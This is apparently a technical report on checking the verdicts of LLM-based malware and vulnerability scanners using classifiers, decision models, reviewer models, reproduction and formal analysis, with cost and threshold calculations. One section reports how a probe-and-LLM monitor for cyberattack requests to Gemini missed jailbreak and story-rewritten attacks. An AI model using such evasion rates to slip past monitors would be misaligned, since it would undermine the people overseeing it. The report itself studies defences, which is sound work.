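The classifier could plausibly transfer to other models because its features don't depend on which model produced the name. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link accounted for 82% of the random forest's feature importance, a measure of how much it relied on each input. A classifier that uses a model's stated confidence or activations would probably transfer less well.

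A handwritten rule that flags any package with no listed maintainers or no GitHub link did just as well, with an average F1 of 0.99 compared with 0.98 for the random forest. A version that required both signs scored 0.55. A team that trains a checking stage should also compare it with a simple rule, since a one-line rule is easier to understand and maintain.

The rule might fail in practice, however. According to Raj and Sahu, PyPI's public interface shows maintainers only to a project's administrators, so the maintainer count is zero for most packages. Their training data included some of the missing counts from elsewhere, but the rule would flag nearly every package for an operator who relied on the public interface alone.

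The paper lists having a model check its own recommendation as a baseline but gives no results for it. The nearest evidence is that the larger Llama model, when it took over from the smaller one, failed on 71 of 85 requests (83.5%), often inventing the same names. Raj and Sahu attribute this to the models' shared training and suggest using a model from another family, which they did not test. The 85 requests were also the hardest ones, and some failures may have been false alarms, since if the stage wrongly rejects "import PIL", it will do so whichever model writes it.

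### Decision models

Since September 2026, companies have offered ready-made classifiers called decision models. A decision model takes text or structured data and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a message from a customer who was charged twice and wants a refund. The company needs to know which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether it asks for a refund, none of which requires a written reply.

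TypeSafe AI announced the first widely known decision model, Jev, on 14 September. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) says the company trained it with a form of reinforcement learning aimed at calibrated probabilities. Jev produces all its answers at once instead of one token at a time, and usually responds within half a second. It costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens, and output is free. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" as a standard design, in which software uses Jev's confidence to decide where to send an item.

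OpenAI opened a similar service to all developers on 22 October. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) says the service is built on GPT-6 Luna and responds up to ten times faster than that model does through the usual interface. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes three uses: checking whether a condition holds, choosing from fixed options, and scoring text or images against a rubric. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) notes that Jev supports the same three types of question and that OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens.

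An operator could give a decision model a flagged package, the language model's verdict and the registry's metadata, then ask whether the verdict is right. This needs no training and costs very little. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) estimates a cost of about a hundred dollars a year for a company with 450,000 security alerts. It suggests closing an alert when the probability that it is benign exceeds 0.97, escalating it when that probability is below 0.6, and otherwise giving it to an analyst.

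Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". As The Hacker News explains, this means only that Jev always outputs one of the permitted answers, which can still be wrong.

The operator may also need to adjust the probabilities using examples it has labelled. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) used Jev to sort messages into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it gave a probability of 1.0, but only 44% when it gave one between 0.6 and 0.7. Temperature scaling with 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by a third.

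Choosing a cut-off also requires labelled examples. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) compared six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant, some of which contained errors such as failed bookings. By default, the services flag a log at a probability of 0.5 or above. A model that gave every faulty log 0.4 and every good one 0.1 would separate them perfectly but flag nothing at that setting. Only three of the six models could reach both 80% precision and 80% recall at any cut-off.

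Better calibration can't make up for missing evidence. The Hacker News cites data from the security company Intezer, which scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts. About 2,600 were infected, and in 51% of those cases the security software had reported the threat as resolved. A decision model that received only "malware detected, threat quarantined, low severity" could reasonably close the alert with high confidence, because most alerts like it are harmless. Intezer has an interest in this conclusion because it sells alert-triage software that gathers further evidence, but the reasoning applies to any classifier.

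### Wrong in the same places

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that decision models and language models mostly make the same mistakes, even though they work very differently. Their study concerns grading rather than security. They compared 5,003 of the models' judgements about how well an answer, essay or conversation met a written criterion with human judgements.

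Researchers tested Jev and Decider, an open-weight decision model from Perplexity, against fast versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The decision models were good substitutes for the language models. Jev was significantly less accurate in four of its 27 comparisons, and Decider in five of its 27. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models across the main comparisons.

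The researchers then took each decision model's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven collections. If a language model gave the same wrong answer, they counted it as a repeat. To estimate how many repeats would occur if the errors were unrelated, they measured how often that language model gave the same wrong answer to similar items.

| | Language-model answers that repeated the error | Expected if errors were unrelated |
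|---|---|---|
| Jev's most confident errors | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider's most confident errors | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Larger models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often. Most of these judgements involved several levels of quality, while a malware verdict usually has two labels. In the closest match, a set of yes-or-no judgements about health advice, language models repeated 44.4% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

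The human labels may be partly responsible. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Rater disagreement doesn't explain the other ten. Shared training is another possible cause, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a close relative of one of the language models in the test, labeled part of Decider's training data. TypeSafe AI has not disclosed what data Jev was trained on.

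Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades in which the decision model answered first and passed its least confident cases to a language model. With the fast language models, the cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with confidence cut-offs chosen on the test data. But on six or seven of the nine collections, depending on the decision model, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

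A checking stage reverses that order, so the 96% figure doesn't show how many of a language model's errors Jev would fail to correct. But the correlation suggests that, in either order, a decision model that reads only the same text as the language model may confidently confirm the verdicts that most need correcting.

### What breaks the stage

A good language model makes few errors for the classifier to learn from, and missed malware is the rarest kind. At 95% recall, an operator needs 2,000 labelled malicious packages to collect 100 misses. Ryan and colleagues had only 370 malicious packages. False alarms are easier to collect, because a model with a false positive rate of 10% produces 100 of them from 1,000 benign packages. A new classifier may therefore learn to correct false alarms long before it can find missed malware.

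More labels help, but with diminishing returns. Shaikh proves a limit on how much worse a learned deferral rule can perform than an ideal one. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels. When labels are very scarce, recalibrating an existing classifier, as Islam did with 50 messages, makes more sense than training one from scratch.

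Changing the language model can immediately make the classifier's estimates wrong. If the old model's runs agreed mostly when it was right, but the new model's runs nearly always agree, the classifier will overestimate how often the new model is right. The labels remain valid, so the operator can run the new model on the same labelled items, record the new verdicts and signals, and retrain the classifier. In the running example, this takes 7,400 calls per run and no new work by analysts.

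Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that repeating their requests later may produce different verdicts, because most of the requests did not specify a fixed version. An operator can detect such changes by running the model on a small labelled set every week and watching the error rates. Individual verdicts are a poor guide, since some change from run to run even when the model has not.

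The items being classified also change over time. Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to misjudge legitimate new packages for months, because these have few maintainers, may lack a GitHub link, and are missing from its fixed list of popular names. A package can also get a new owner after the classifier has learned to treat its name as safe. They suggest updating the list every month, retraining every quarter and monitoring false alarms, but their system does none of this yet. They also did not test what happens if attackers give their packages convincing metadata.

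In the charting example, an attacker might steal the six-year-old account instead of joining the project with a new one. The classifier would then give the attacker's version a 32% chance of being malicious rather than 88%. The stage would still defer it, but an analyst who started with the highest probabilities would reach it later. If such thefts became common, the ratio of 0.2 for old accounts would be wrong, and correcting it would require newly labelled attacks.

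Overturned verdicts are the hardest to monitor. When the stage wrongly overturns a "malicious" verdict, the package is released and nobody may notice until it does harm, whereas the publisher of a wrongly blocked package has a reason to complain. If the operator later adds all released packages to the training data as benign, the next classifier will learn to label this kind of malware as benign.

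Suppose the stage overturns the flags on 600 packages, 6 of which are malicious. If analysts review 60 of the 600 at random, there is a 53% chance that they will find none of the six. When a sample of 60 contains no malicious packages, their true share could still be nearly 5%, or about 29 of the 600. An operator therefore has to keep running small reviews and combine their results before relying on them.

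The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the cases that look doubtful would miss the classifier's confident errors. In the next training set, each reviewed package should count ten times, because it also represents nine others that nobody checked. The operator can also run the stage for a few weeks before letting it overturn anything, while analysts continue to review every flag. This shows which malicious packages the stage would have released and provides new labels.

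## How do errors combine across stages, and where should thresholds be set?

A classifier that checks the model's verdicts corrects some errors and adds a few new ones. To predict how well the system will work, an operator has to combine the error rates of the two stages. The operator also has to decide how high the classifier's confidence score must be before it overturns a verdict.

### Multiplying the rates

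Suppose the system raises an alarm only when the model flags a package and the classifier confirms the flag. Then:

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The model has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁. Of the packages the model flags, the classifier keeps a fraction r₂ of the malicious ones and f₂ of the benign ones.

The rule comes from work on finding faces in photographs. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector with 38 stages, each of which lowered both the detection rate and the false positive rate. In a longer account, Viola and Jones gave the example of ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of other image regions. Together, the stages keep about 90% of the faces but only 6 in a million of the other regions.

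In the running example, the model flags 95 malicious packages and 730 benign ones. If the classifier keeps 97% of the correct flags and 10% of the false alarms, 92 malicious and 73 benign packages remain flagged. Recall falls from 95% to 92%, the false positive rate falls from 10% to 1%, and precision rises from 11.5% to 56%.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The check multiplies the odds that an alarm is right by r₂/f₂, here 0.97/0.10, or 9.7, so they rise from 0.13 to 1.26. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *Agentic Security* for pairs of programs that score simulated attacks on AI models. They warn that the second program adds nothing once the two programs' errors correlate.

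### What correlated errors do to precision

The product rule is exact only if r₂ and f₂ are measured on packages that the model has already flagged. An operator who tests the classifier on ordinary benign packages may measure a false positive rate of 10%, then find that the classifier also flags half of the model's false alarms. Viola and Jones noticed a similar effect with images, where the regions that reached their later stages were harder to classify than typical ones.

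Suppose the model and the classifier, each tested alone, flag 10% of benign packages. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors on those packages, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if both flag exactly the same ones. The classifier then also flags a fraction 0.1 + 0.9ρ of the model's false alarms.

| Correlation | False alarms kept | False alarms left, of 730 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
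| 0 | 10% | 73 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 139 | 40% |
| 0.44 | 50% | 365 | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 730 | 11% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of false alarms left. At a correlation of 1, the check removes no false alarms but still loses three malicious packages. Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models and language models share many confident errors, so the correlation could be well above zero for a classifier that reads the same text as the model.

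### Why repeating the check soon stops helping

If some false alarms fool the classifier every time, further checks remove a smaller share of false alarms than the first. Suppose 36 of the 730 false alarms always fool it, while each of the other 694 has a 5.3% chance of fooling it on each check. The first check still removes 90% of the false alarms and leaves 73, as before. The table shows what further checks would do, assuming that each one also loses 3% of the remaining malicious packages.

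| Checks | False alarms left if errors are unrelated | False alarms left with 36 hard cases | Malicious packages still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 | 92 |
| 2 | 7 | 38 | 89 |
| 3 | 1 | 36 | 87 |

With the hard cases, the third check removes about two false alarms and loses about three malicious packages.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general theory of how errors combine across checks. The errors that survive early checks are the ones the checker tends to miss, so each later check removes a smaller share of them. In the paper's main example, half of the initial answers are wrong, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. Further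 checks can make the accepted answers less reliable if right answers that nearly always pass are rarer than wrong answers that nearly always pass.

Han's numbers come from calculations and simulated data, so they show how large the effect could be but don't measure it in real models. But an operator can estimate the correlation by running a checker twice on each known false alarm. In the example above, the checker keeps 10% of them on each run, so it would keep 1% on both runs if its verdicts were independent. With the 36 hard cases, it keeps 5.2% on both, which gives a correlation of (0.052 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.47. The test has to use the model's own false alarms, because a checker may do much better on other kinds of error.

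A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so running it twice adds nothing. Han recommends a different kind of checker, such as one from another model family or one that uses different evidence. But changing the model family may not be enough. Han cites a study in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, together supplied only about as much information as two independent judges.

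### Malware that the model passed

Checking only the content the model flags can't raise recall above the model's 95%. Viola and Jones's face detector had the same limit, because a rejection at any stage was final. They therefore adjusted the first stage until it kept every face in a test set, although it also kept 40% of the non-faces.

An operator could similarly tell the model to flag anything doubtful. Suppose this raises the model's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 30%. If the classifier's rates stay the same, the system flags 96 malicious packages and 219 benign ones. Compared with the original design, it catches four more malicious packages and raises 146 more false alarms.

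The other option is to have the classifier check benign verdicts as well. Let m be the share of missed malware that it flags, and w the share of correctly passed packages that it wrongly flags. Then:

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ + (1 − r₁) × m

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ + (1 − f₁) × w

Suppose m is 60% and w is 1%. The classifier flags 3 malicious and 66 benign packages among the 6,575 that the model passed. The system now catches 95 of the 100 malicious packages, but its false alarms rise from 73 to 139 and its precision falls from 56% to 41%. About 4% of the new alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one in 2,190 of the benign packages it checks.

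A trained classifier takes little compute to run. At 10 minutes each, an analyst would need about 1,100 hours to review the 6,575 packages, but less than 12 hours to review the 69 new alarms.

### A cut-off from the cost of each error

Whether three more malicious packages are worth 66 more false alarms depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, C_false the cost of keeping a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of overturning a right one. Keeping the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and overturning it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Overturning is cheaper when

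p < C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm takes $10 of an analyst's time, and a malicious package that the registry releases does $990 of damage on average, the system should keep an alarm when the package's chance of being malicious is above 10/(10 + 990), or 1%. In the charting example from the previous section, the genuine version had a 0.5% chance of being malicious. Keeping that alarm has an expected cost of $9.95 and overturning it $4.95, so the system should overturn it. The attacker's version had an 88% chance. Keeping that alarm has an expected cost of $1.20 and overturning it $871.20, so the system should keep it.

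The same cut-off applies to benign verdicts. If the model had judged the attacker's version benign, that version would still have had a 2.7% chance of being malicious, so the system should flag it. Checking all the benign verdicts also saves money at these prices, because it prevents $2,970 of damage for $660 of wasted reviews.

An operator can also use the rule to spot unrealistic cost estimates. In the running example, 1.35% of all packages are malicious, which is above the 1% cut-off, so even without a model, reviewing every package would cost less than releasing them all unchecked. If that seems absurd to the operator, they have probably set the cost of a miss too high or the cost of a review too low.

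The classifier's probabilities have to be well calibrated at the registry's real base rate. If 3% of the packages it rates at 0.5% are actually malicious, the expected loss from overturning the alarms on those packages is about three times the expected loss from keeping them.

An operator can also weight the two kinds of error differently during training. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, counted a missed face as several times worse than a false detection. Their training method builds a classifier in rounds. Extra weight given to faces only at the start lost its effect after the first round, so they spread it over all the rounds. At a detection rate of 91%, their detector made about half as many false detections as one trained in the usual way.

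### Two cut-offs and a band between them

With one cut-off, an analyst reviews every alarm that remains. If the system can also block a package without review, it has three choices:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release the package | p × C_miss |
| Block it | (1 − p) × C_block |
| Defer it to an analyst | C_review |

C_block is the cost of blocking a harmless package. In the table, we assume that the analyst always decides correctly. Deferring is cheapest when p is between C_review/C_miss and 1 − C_review/C_block. If a wrong block costs $200, these cut-offs are about 1% and 95%, as in the charting example.

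If analysts receive more packages than they can review, the operator can raise the assumed price of a review until the workload fits. At $50 a review, the system would release packages with less than about a 5% chance of being malicious, block those above 75%, and send the rest to analysts.

### The Gemini cascade

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a real system with two cut-offs. The system looks for users who ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks, which is a different task from judging malware. Its first stage is a probe, a small trained classifier that uses little compute and reads Gemini's internal activity as Gemini processes a request. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower cut-off, and as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. It sends only the requests in between to a separate language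 model.

The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models in the test, had different weaknesses, which is why combining them can help.

| Error rate | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
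| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. It also reports that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. That was probably at a different setting, since sending 8% of requests to Flash would normally cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. Sending more requests to Flash eventually raised the error, because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

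The savings are clear, but the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

To set the cut-offs, the researchers sorted requests by the probe's score and started by sending all of them to the language model. They worked inwards from both ends, at each step letting the probe decide the requests that added the least error per language model call avoided. An operator could set thresholds for a checking stage the same way, starting with an analyst reviewing every verdict and gradually letting the classifier decide the clearest cases.

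The team's measure of error gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security questions. The weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so a missed attack can count for more than a false alarm despite its smaller weight. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would add about 1,000 times as much to the measure as one false alarm on an ordinary request.

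### Turning an error budget into a cut-off

Some operators can't put a price on errors but can state a limit, such as overturning no more than 5% of right flags. Conformal prediction, a method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, turns such a limit into a cut-off. It could work like this for a checking stage:

1. Collect 99 flags that are known to be right and that the classifier did not train on.
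2. Give each one a doubt score, which is 1 minus the classifier's probability that the flag is right.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the cut-off.
4. Overturn a new flag only if its doubt score is above the cut-off.

If a new correct flag comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Only five of those ranks are above the cut-off, so the system has at most a 5% chance of overturning the flag. This limit holds even if the classifier is poor or badly calibrated, but a poor classifier will remove few false alarms at that cut-off.

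In general, with n examples and an error budget α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. A budget of 1% needs at least 99 examples. The examples should all be correct flags. If the 5% budget covered all packages, a program that always answered "benign" would meet it.

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies this method at every stage of a cascade. Each stage rules out the answers whose scores are above its cut-off. If exactly one answer is left, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it passes the question to the next stage. With K stages and an error limit of α at each, the chance of accepting a wrong answer this way is at most K × α. An operator with two stages who wants an overall limit of 5% can therefore set the limit at each stage to 2.5%.

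Dou and colleagues tested two-stage cascades on multiple-choice questions, with an error limit of 10% per stage. The Llama cascade eliminated the right answer at most 12% of the time on six of the eight question sets they highlight, and 12.4% and 13.0% of the time on the other two. All eight rates were below the guaranteed limit of 20%. The guarantee does not limit how many questions the system defers. On two of the hardest sets, the first model never narrowed the choice to one answer, so every question went to the larger model.

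A related method limits the error rate among the verdicts a system accepts. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a cascade that learns from its stronger model. For each possible confidence cut-off, software counts the errors among the accepted verdicts in a labelled set, then calculates the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with that count. For example, 3 errors in 300 accepted verdicts is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That cut-off would meet a maximum error rate of 3%, but not 2%.

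### Why attackers and new data break the guarantee

Conformal guarantees assume that old and new items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the items is equally likely. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the formal definition. A registry can't count on exchangeability, because malware changes over time and attackers can respond to the scanner.

According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), true labels for malware usually arrive late, so the error rate can rise well before an operator can measure it. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) reports that a classifier's F1 dropped to 0.72 on a dataset of packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it.

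An attacker who can test packages against the scanner will keep the ones that get through, so the system may overturn far more correct flags than the budget allows.

One defence is to withhold the verdict on unfamiliar items. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes two systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that do this when malware changes. Such systems can use a conformal p-value, the share of earlier items that looked at least as unusual as the new one. If only 1 of 99 earlier items looked at least as unusual, the p-value is about 0.01 and the system withholds its verdict. This does not help with malware that an attacker has made to look ordinary.

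Watching the p-values for signs of change can also fail. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that they can keep their normal pattern even after a drastic change in the data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method whose guarantee covers any mixture of the sources in its calibration data. A registry that used this method would have some protection against changes in how common known kinds of attack are, but none against new kinds. The registry would still need to label recent packages and recalculate its cut-offs regularly.

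### How many stages are worth having

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, May 2026) tested whether longer cascades are more accurate for the same budget. It used eight language models, five sets of questions and coding problems, and nine ways of deciding when to pass a question to a more expensive model. Two-model cascades were, on average, 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

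This is partly because a longer cascade has more settings to choose, so the settings that work best on the calibration questions may not work best on new ones. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the settings on the same questions, adding a third model gained at most 0.9 points at any budget.

The larger reason is that hard questions are often hard for every model. If a low confidence score mostly identifies such questions, the cascade pays for a stronger model that also gets them wrong. Bouchard derives a formula for this. For two models, the gain in accuracy over passing on the same share of questions at random, averaged over all possible shares, is

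a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same score separates the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a₁ is 70%, a₂ is 85%, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. The gain is 5.0 percentage points if AUROC₂ is 0.6 but only 2.5 points if AUROC₂ is also 0.8, even though the score is equally good at finding the first model's errors in both cases.

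Simulated scores had the same effect. When a score had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five sets. When the score also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gain disappeared. The real scores had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

Bouchard also shows how to divide a budget among the stages. At the best settings, the last dollar spent at each cut-off buys the same gain in accuracy. For example, suppose that sending 100 more packages to a stronger model would correct four verdicts for $2, while sending 100 more to analysts would correct ten for $1,000. The operator should send more packages to the model and fewer to the analysts until an extra dollar spent on either would correct the same number of verdicts. If some errors cost more than others, the operator should compare the money saved rather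 than the number of verdicts corrected.

The experiment covered one group of models and no security tasks. Every later stage was a language model given the same question, so a third stage that brings new evidence, such as an analyst who can see the registry's upload records, might still be useful.

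## When is another kind of check better than a trained classifier?

A trained classifier needs labelled examples, and it can't establish what a particular program does. A second language model can review the evidence instead, a test may reproduce the reported behaviour, and program analysis can sometimes prove that the behaviour is impossible. People can review the verdicts still in doubt.

The two main studies in this section, one of a website scanner and one of warnings about the Linux kernel, concern accidental software flaws. Their results apply only partly to malicious content, because a flaw has an exact definition, such as writing past the end of an array, and "malicious" usually doesn't.

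### A second language model

A reviewing model needs no training, but its usefulness depends on the information it is given. Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and then review its own verdicts in the same conversation. When the model reread its investigation and revised it, it corrected 16 verdicts and changed 79 from right to wrong. When it wrote and answered checking questions before revising, it corrected 25 and changed 132 from right to wrong.

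The researchers then built AIDA, in which the same model plays three roles with separate views of the case:

1. The strategist searches the logs and commits to a verdict, citing the records that support it.
2. The adversary sees the verdict and the records, but not the strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence.
3. The judge decides or asks for another search. Closing an alert requires evidence of a harmless cause or a thorough search.

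The judge overturned 31 of the strategist's 43 false alarms. Those were its only changes, so it made no wrong reversals but also caught none of the attacks that the strategist had missed. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best simpler method, but that improvement came entirely from the strategist, which searched more before closing an alert.

A trained classifier might have done just as well on this test. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues left out trained classifiers because training one requires labelled alerts from the same company. An operator who has such labels should try a classifier first.

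A second test, with more varied attacks, is better evidence for AIDA. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks and raised 2 false alarms among 317 benign alerts. It missed one attack because the strategist's search was too narrow, and all three roles agreed based on the incomplete evidence. A reviewer can't make up for a poor search if it is given only what the first model collected, and similar models tend to share errors anyway.

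AIDA costs about 11 cents and takes 13 seconds per alert. On a sample of 300 alerts, leaving out the adversary cut token use by more than half with no significant loss of accuracy. Operators can also save money by reviewing fewer items. *SkillSieve* (2026) describes a scanner for agent skills in which simple static checks clear about 86% of skills without calling a model. Several models vote only on high-risk skills and debate them if necessary.

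### Checking a scanner's findings

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check a web vulnerability scanner, which sends attack-like requests to a website and looks for signs that one has worked. The test had 200 cases on two practice websites, and 87 of the cases had real flaws. Used alone, six models found 95.4 to 100% of the flaws but had false positive rates of 49.6 to 85.0%. The scanner, Burp Suite, found 70 of the 87 flaws (80.5%) and raised 21 false alarms, a false positive rate of 18.6%.

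Burp Suite groups its findings by web address, which turned these 91 findings into about 30 alerts. When the models gave one verdict per alert, the best results removed 9 of the 21 false alarms but also 25 of the 70 real flaws. Deleting the same number of findings (34) at random would have removed about 8 false alarms and 26 real flaws, so the check was hardly better than chance.

Grouping limits what any checker can achieve. Suppose a scanner puts three real flaws and one false alarm in alert A, and two false alarms in alert B. A checker that knows the truth about every finding still has only four options if it must give one verdict per alert:

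| Decision | False alarms removed, of 3 | Real flaws lost, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both alerts | 0 | 0 |
| Reject B | 2 | 0 |
| Reject A | 1 | 3 |
| Reject both | 3 | 3 |

If it could judge each finding separately, it would remove all three false alarms and lose nothing. Separate verdicts can always reproduce a grouped result by treating every finding in a group alike, but the reverse isn't always possible, even with a better model. In the test, all 21 false alarms were in about five alerts that also contained real flaws.

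Sun and colleagues then had software resend the request behind each finding, and asked the model GLM-4 to judge each fresh response separately.

| | False alarms removed, of 21 | Real flaws kept, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per alert (best result) | 9 | 45 |
| One verdict per finding | 10 | 48 |
| One verdict per finding, with guidance on where to find evidence | 10 | 54 |

When the model used the scanner's stored responses instead of fresh ones, it removed only 7 false alarms.

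The gain is small, and the test included only 21 false alarms, so the share removed could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 76%, and the benefit of the extra guidance could be due to chance. With the guidance, the model removed ten false alarms, all about SQL injection, in which a website runs an attacker's text as a database command. But it also rejected 13 of the 18 real SQL injection flaws, because real and false cases produced similar error messages. It removed none of the four false alarms about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser. The text of a response doesn't show whether a browser would run the script.

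Separate verdicts worked better with a second scanner, ZAP. They removed 8 of ZAP's 27 false alarms and kept 48 of the 55 real flaws it had found. The seven real flaws they wrongly removed involved commands that left no visible output in the response.

The grouping limit applies fully to malicious content because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's email account and sends 3 phishing emails among 40 ordinary ones. A filter that gives one verdict per sender must either deliver the phishing emails or block the ordinary emails too.

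### Running the code to confirm a claim

In the scanner study, a model still interpreted each response. A stricter test accepts only behaviour that ordinary software can detect. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for out-of-bounds memory accesses in compiled programs. After a language model proposes a flaw, other models write an input to trigger it and run the program under a debugger and a memory checker. The system confirms the flaw only if the program's behaviour matches the proposal.

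The system wrongly confirmed two of the 957 proposals it checked. Each check took about 276 seconds and cost $1.79. The system found 18 of 20 known flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, raised no false alarms but found only 2 of the 20, with eight hours spent on each flaw. Reproducing a flaw is strong evidence that it is real, but it is hard to find an input that triggers it.

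For malicious content, the equivalent is to run a package in isolation or open a link in a disposable browser. If a package sends a password file to an unknown server, planted comments don't change that evidence, though an analyst may still have to rule out an authorised security test. A run that shows nothing malicious is much weaker evidence, because malware can wait or look for signs of a test machine. The compromised LiteLLM package seemed clean until the test program started its proxy server. Operators can therefore use reproduction to confirm a flag, but a failed attempt is not enough to clear one.

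### Proving that a warning is false

One harmful run of a program is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning means claiming that no run can trigger the bug. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a language model's explanation can't support that claim. Their system, EVIDENT, decides using Frama-C/Eva, an analyser that accounts for every value a variable could take.

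Precise analysis of the whole Linux kernel is impractical, so EVIDENT analyses a small part of it in four steps:

1. A detector issues a warning that lists where untrusted data enters, the route it takes and the operation it might break.
2. A language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the relevant kernel code. Every number that the harness supplies must be free to take any value its type allows.
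3. Software checks that the harness hasn't narrowed those values, that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and that it hasn't skipped part of the reported route. If a check fails, the model tries again.
4. Eva analyses the harness. EVIDENT removes the warning only if Eva rules out the error.

Step 3 matters because a harness can hide a bug. In one Android driver, the code rejects any number above 16 before using it to limit writes to a 16-slot array, but a large negative number passes that check and becomes 17 when stored in a smaller variable. Earlier, a filter based on language models and a manual review had both missed this bug. A model could repeat the mistake by writing a harness that allows only numbers from 0 to 16. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the driver would still have the bug.

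Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs. Depending on which of four language models it used, EVIDENT removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms (48.8 to 63.8%), and it missed none of the real bugs. The table compares EVIDENT with systems in which GPT-5.5 made the final decision. BugLens is a filter for this kind of warning, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

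| System, using GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs missed, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

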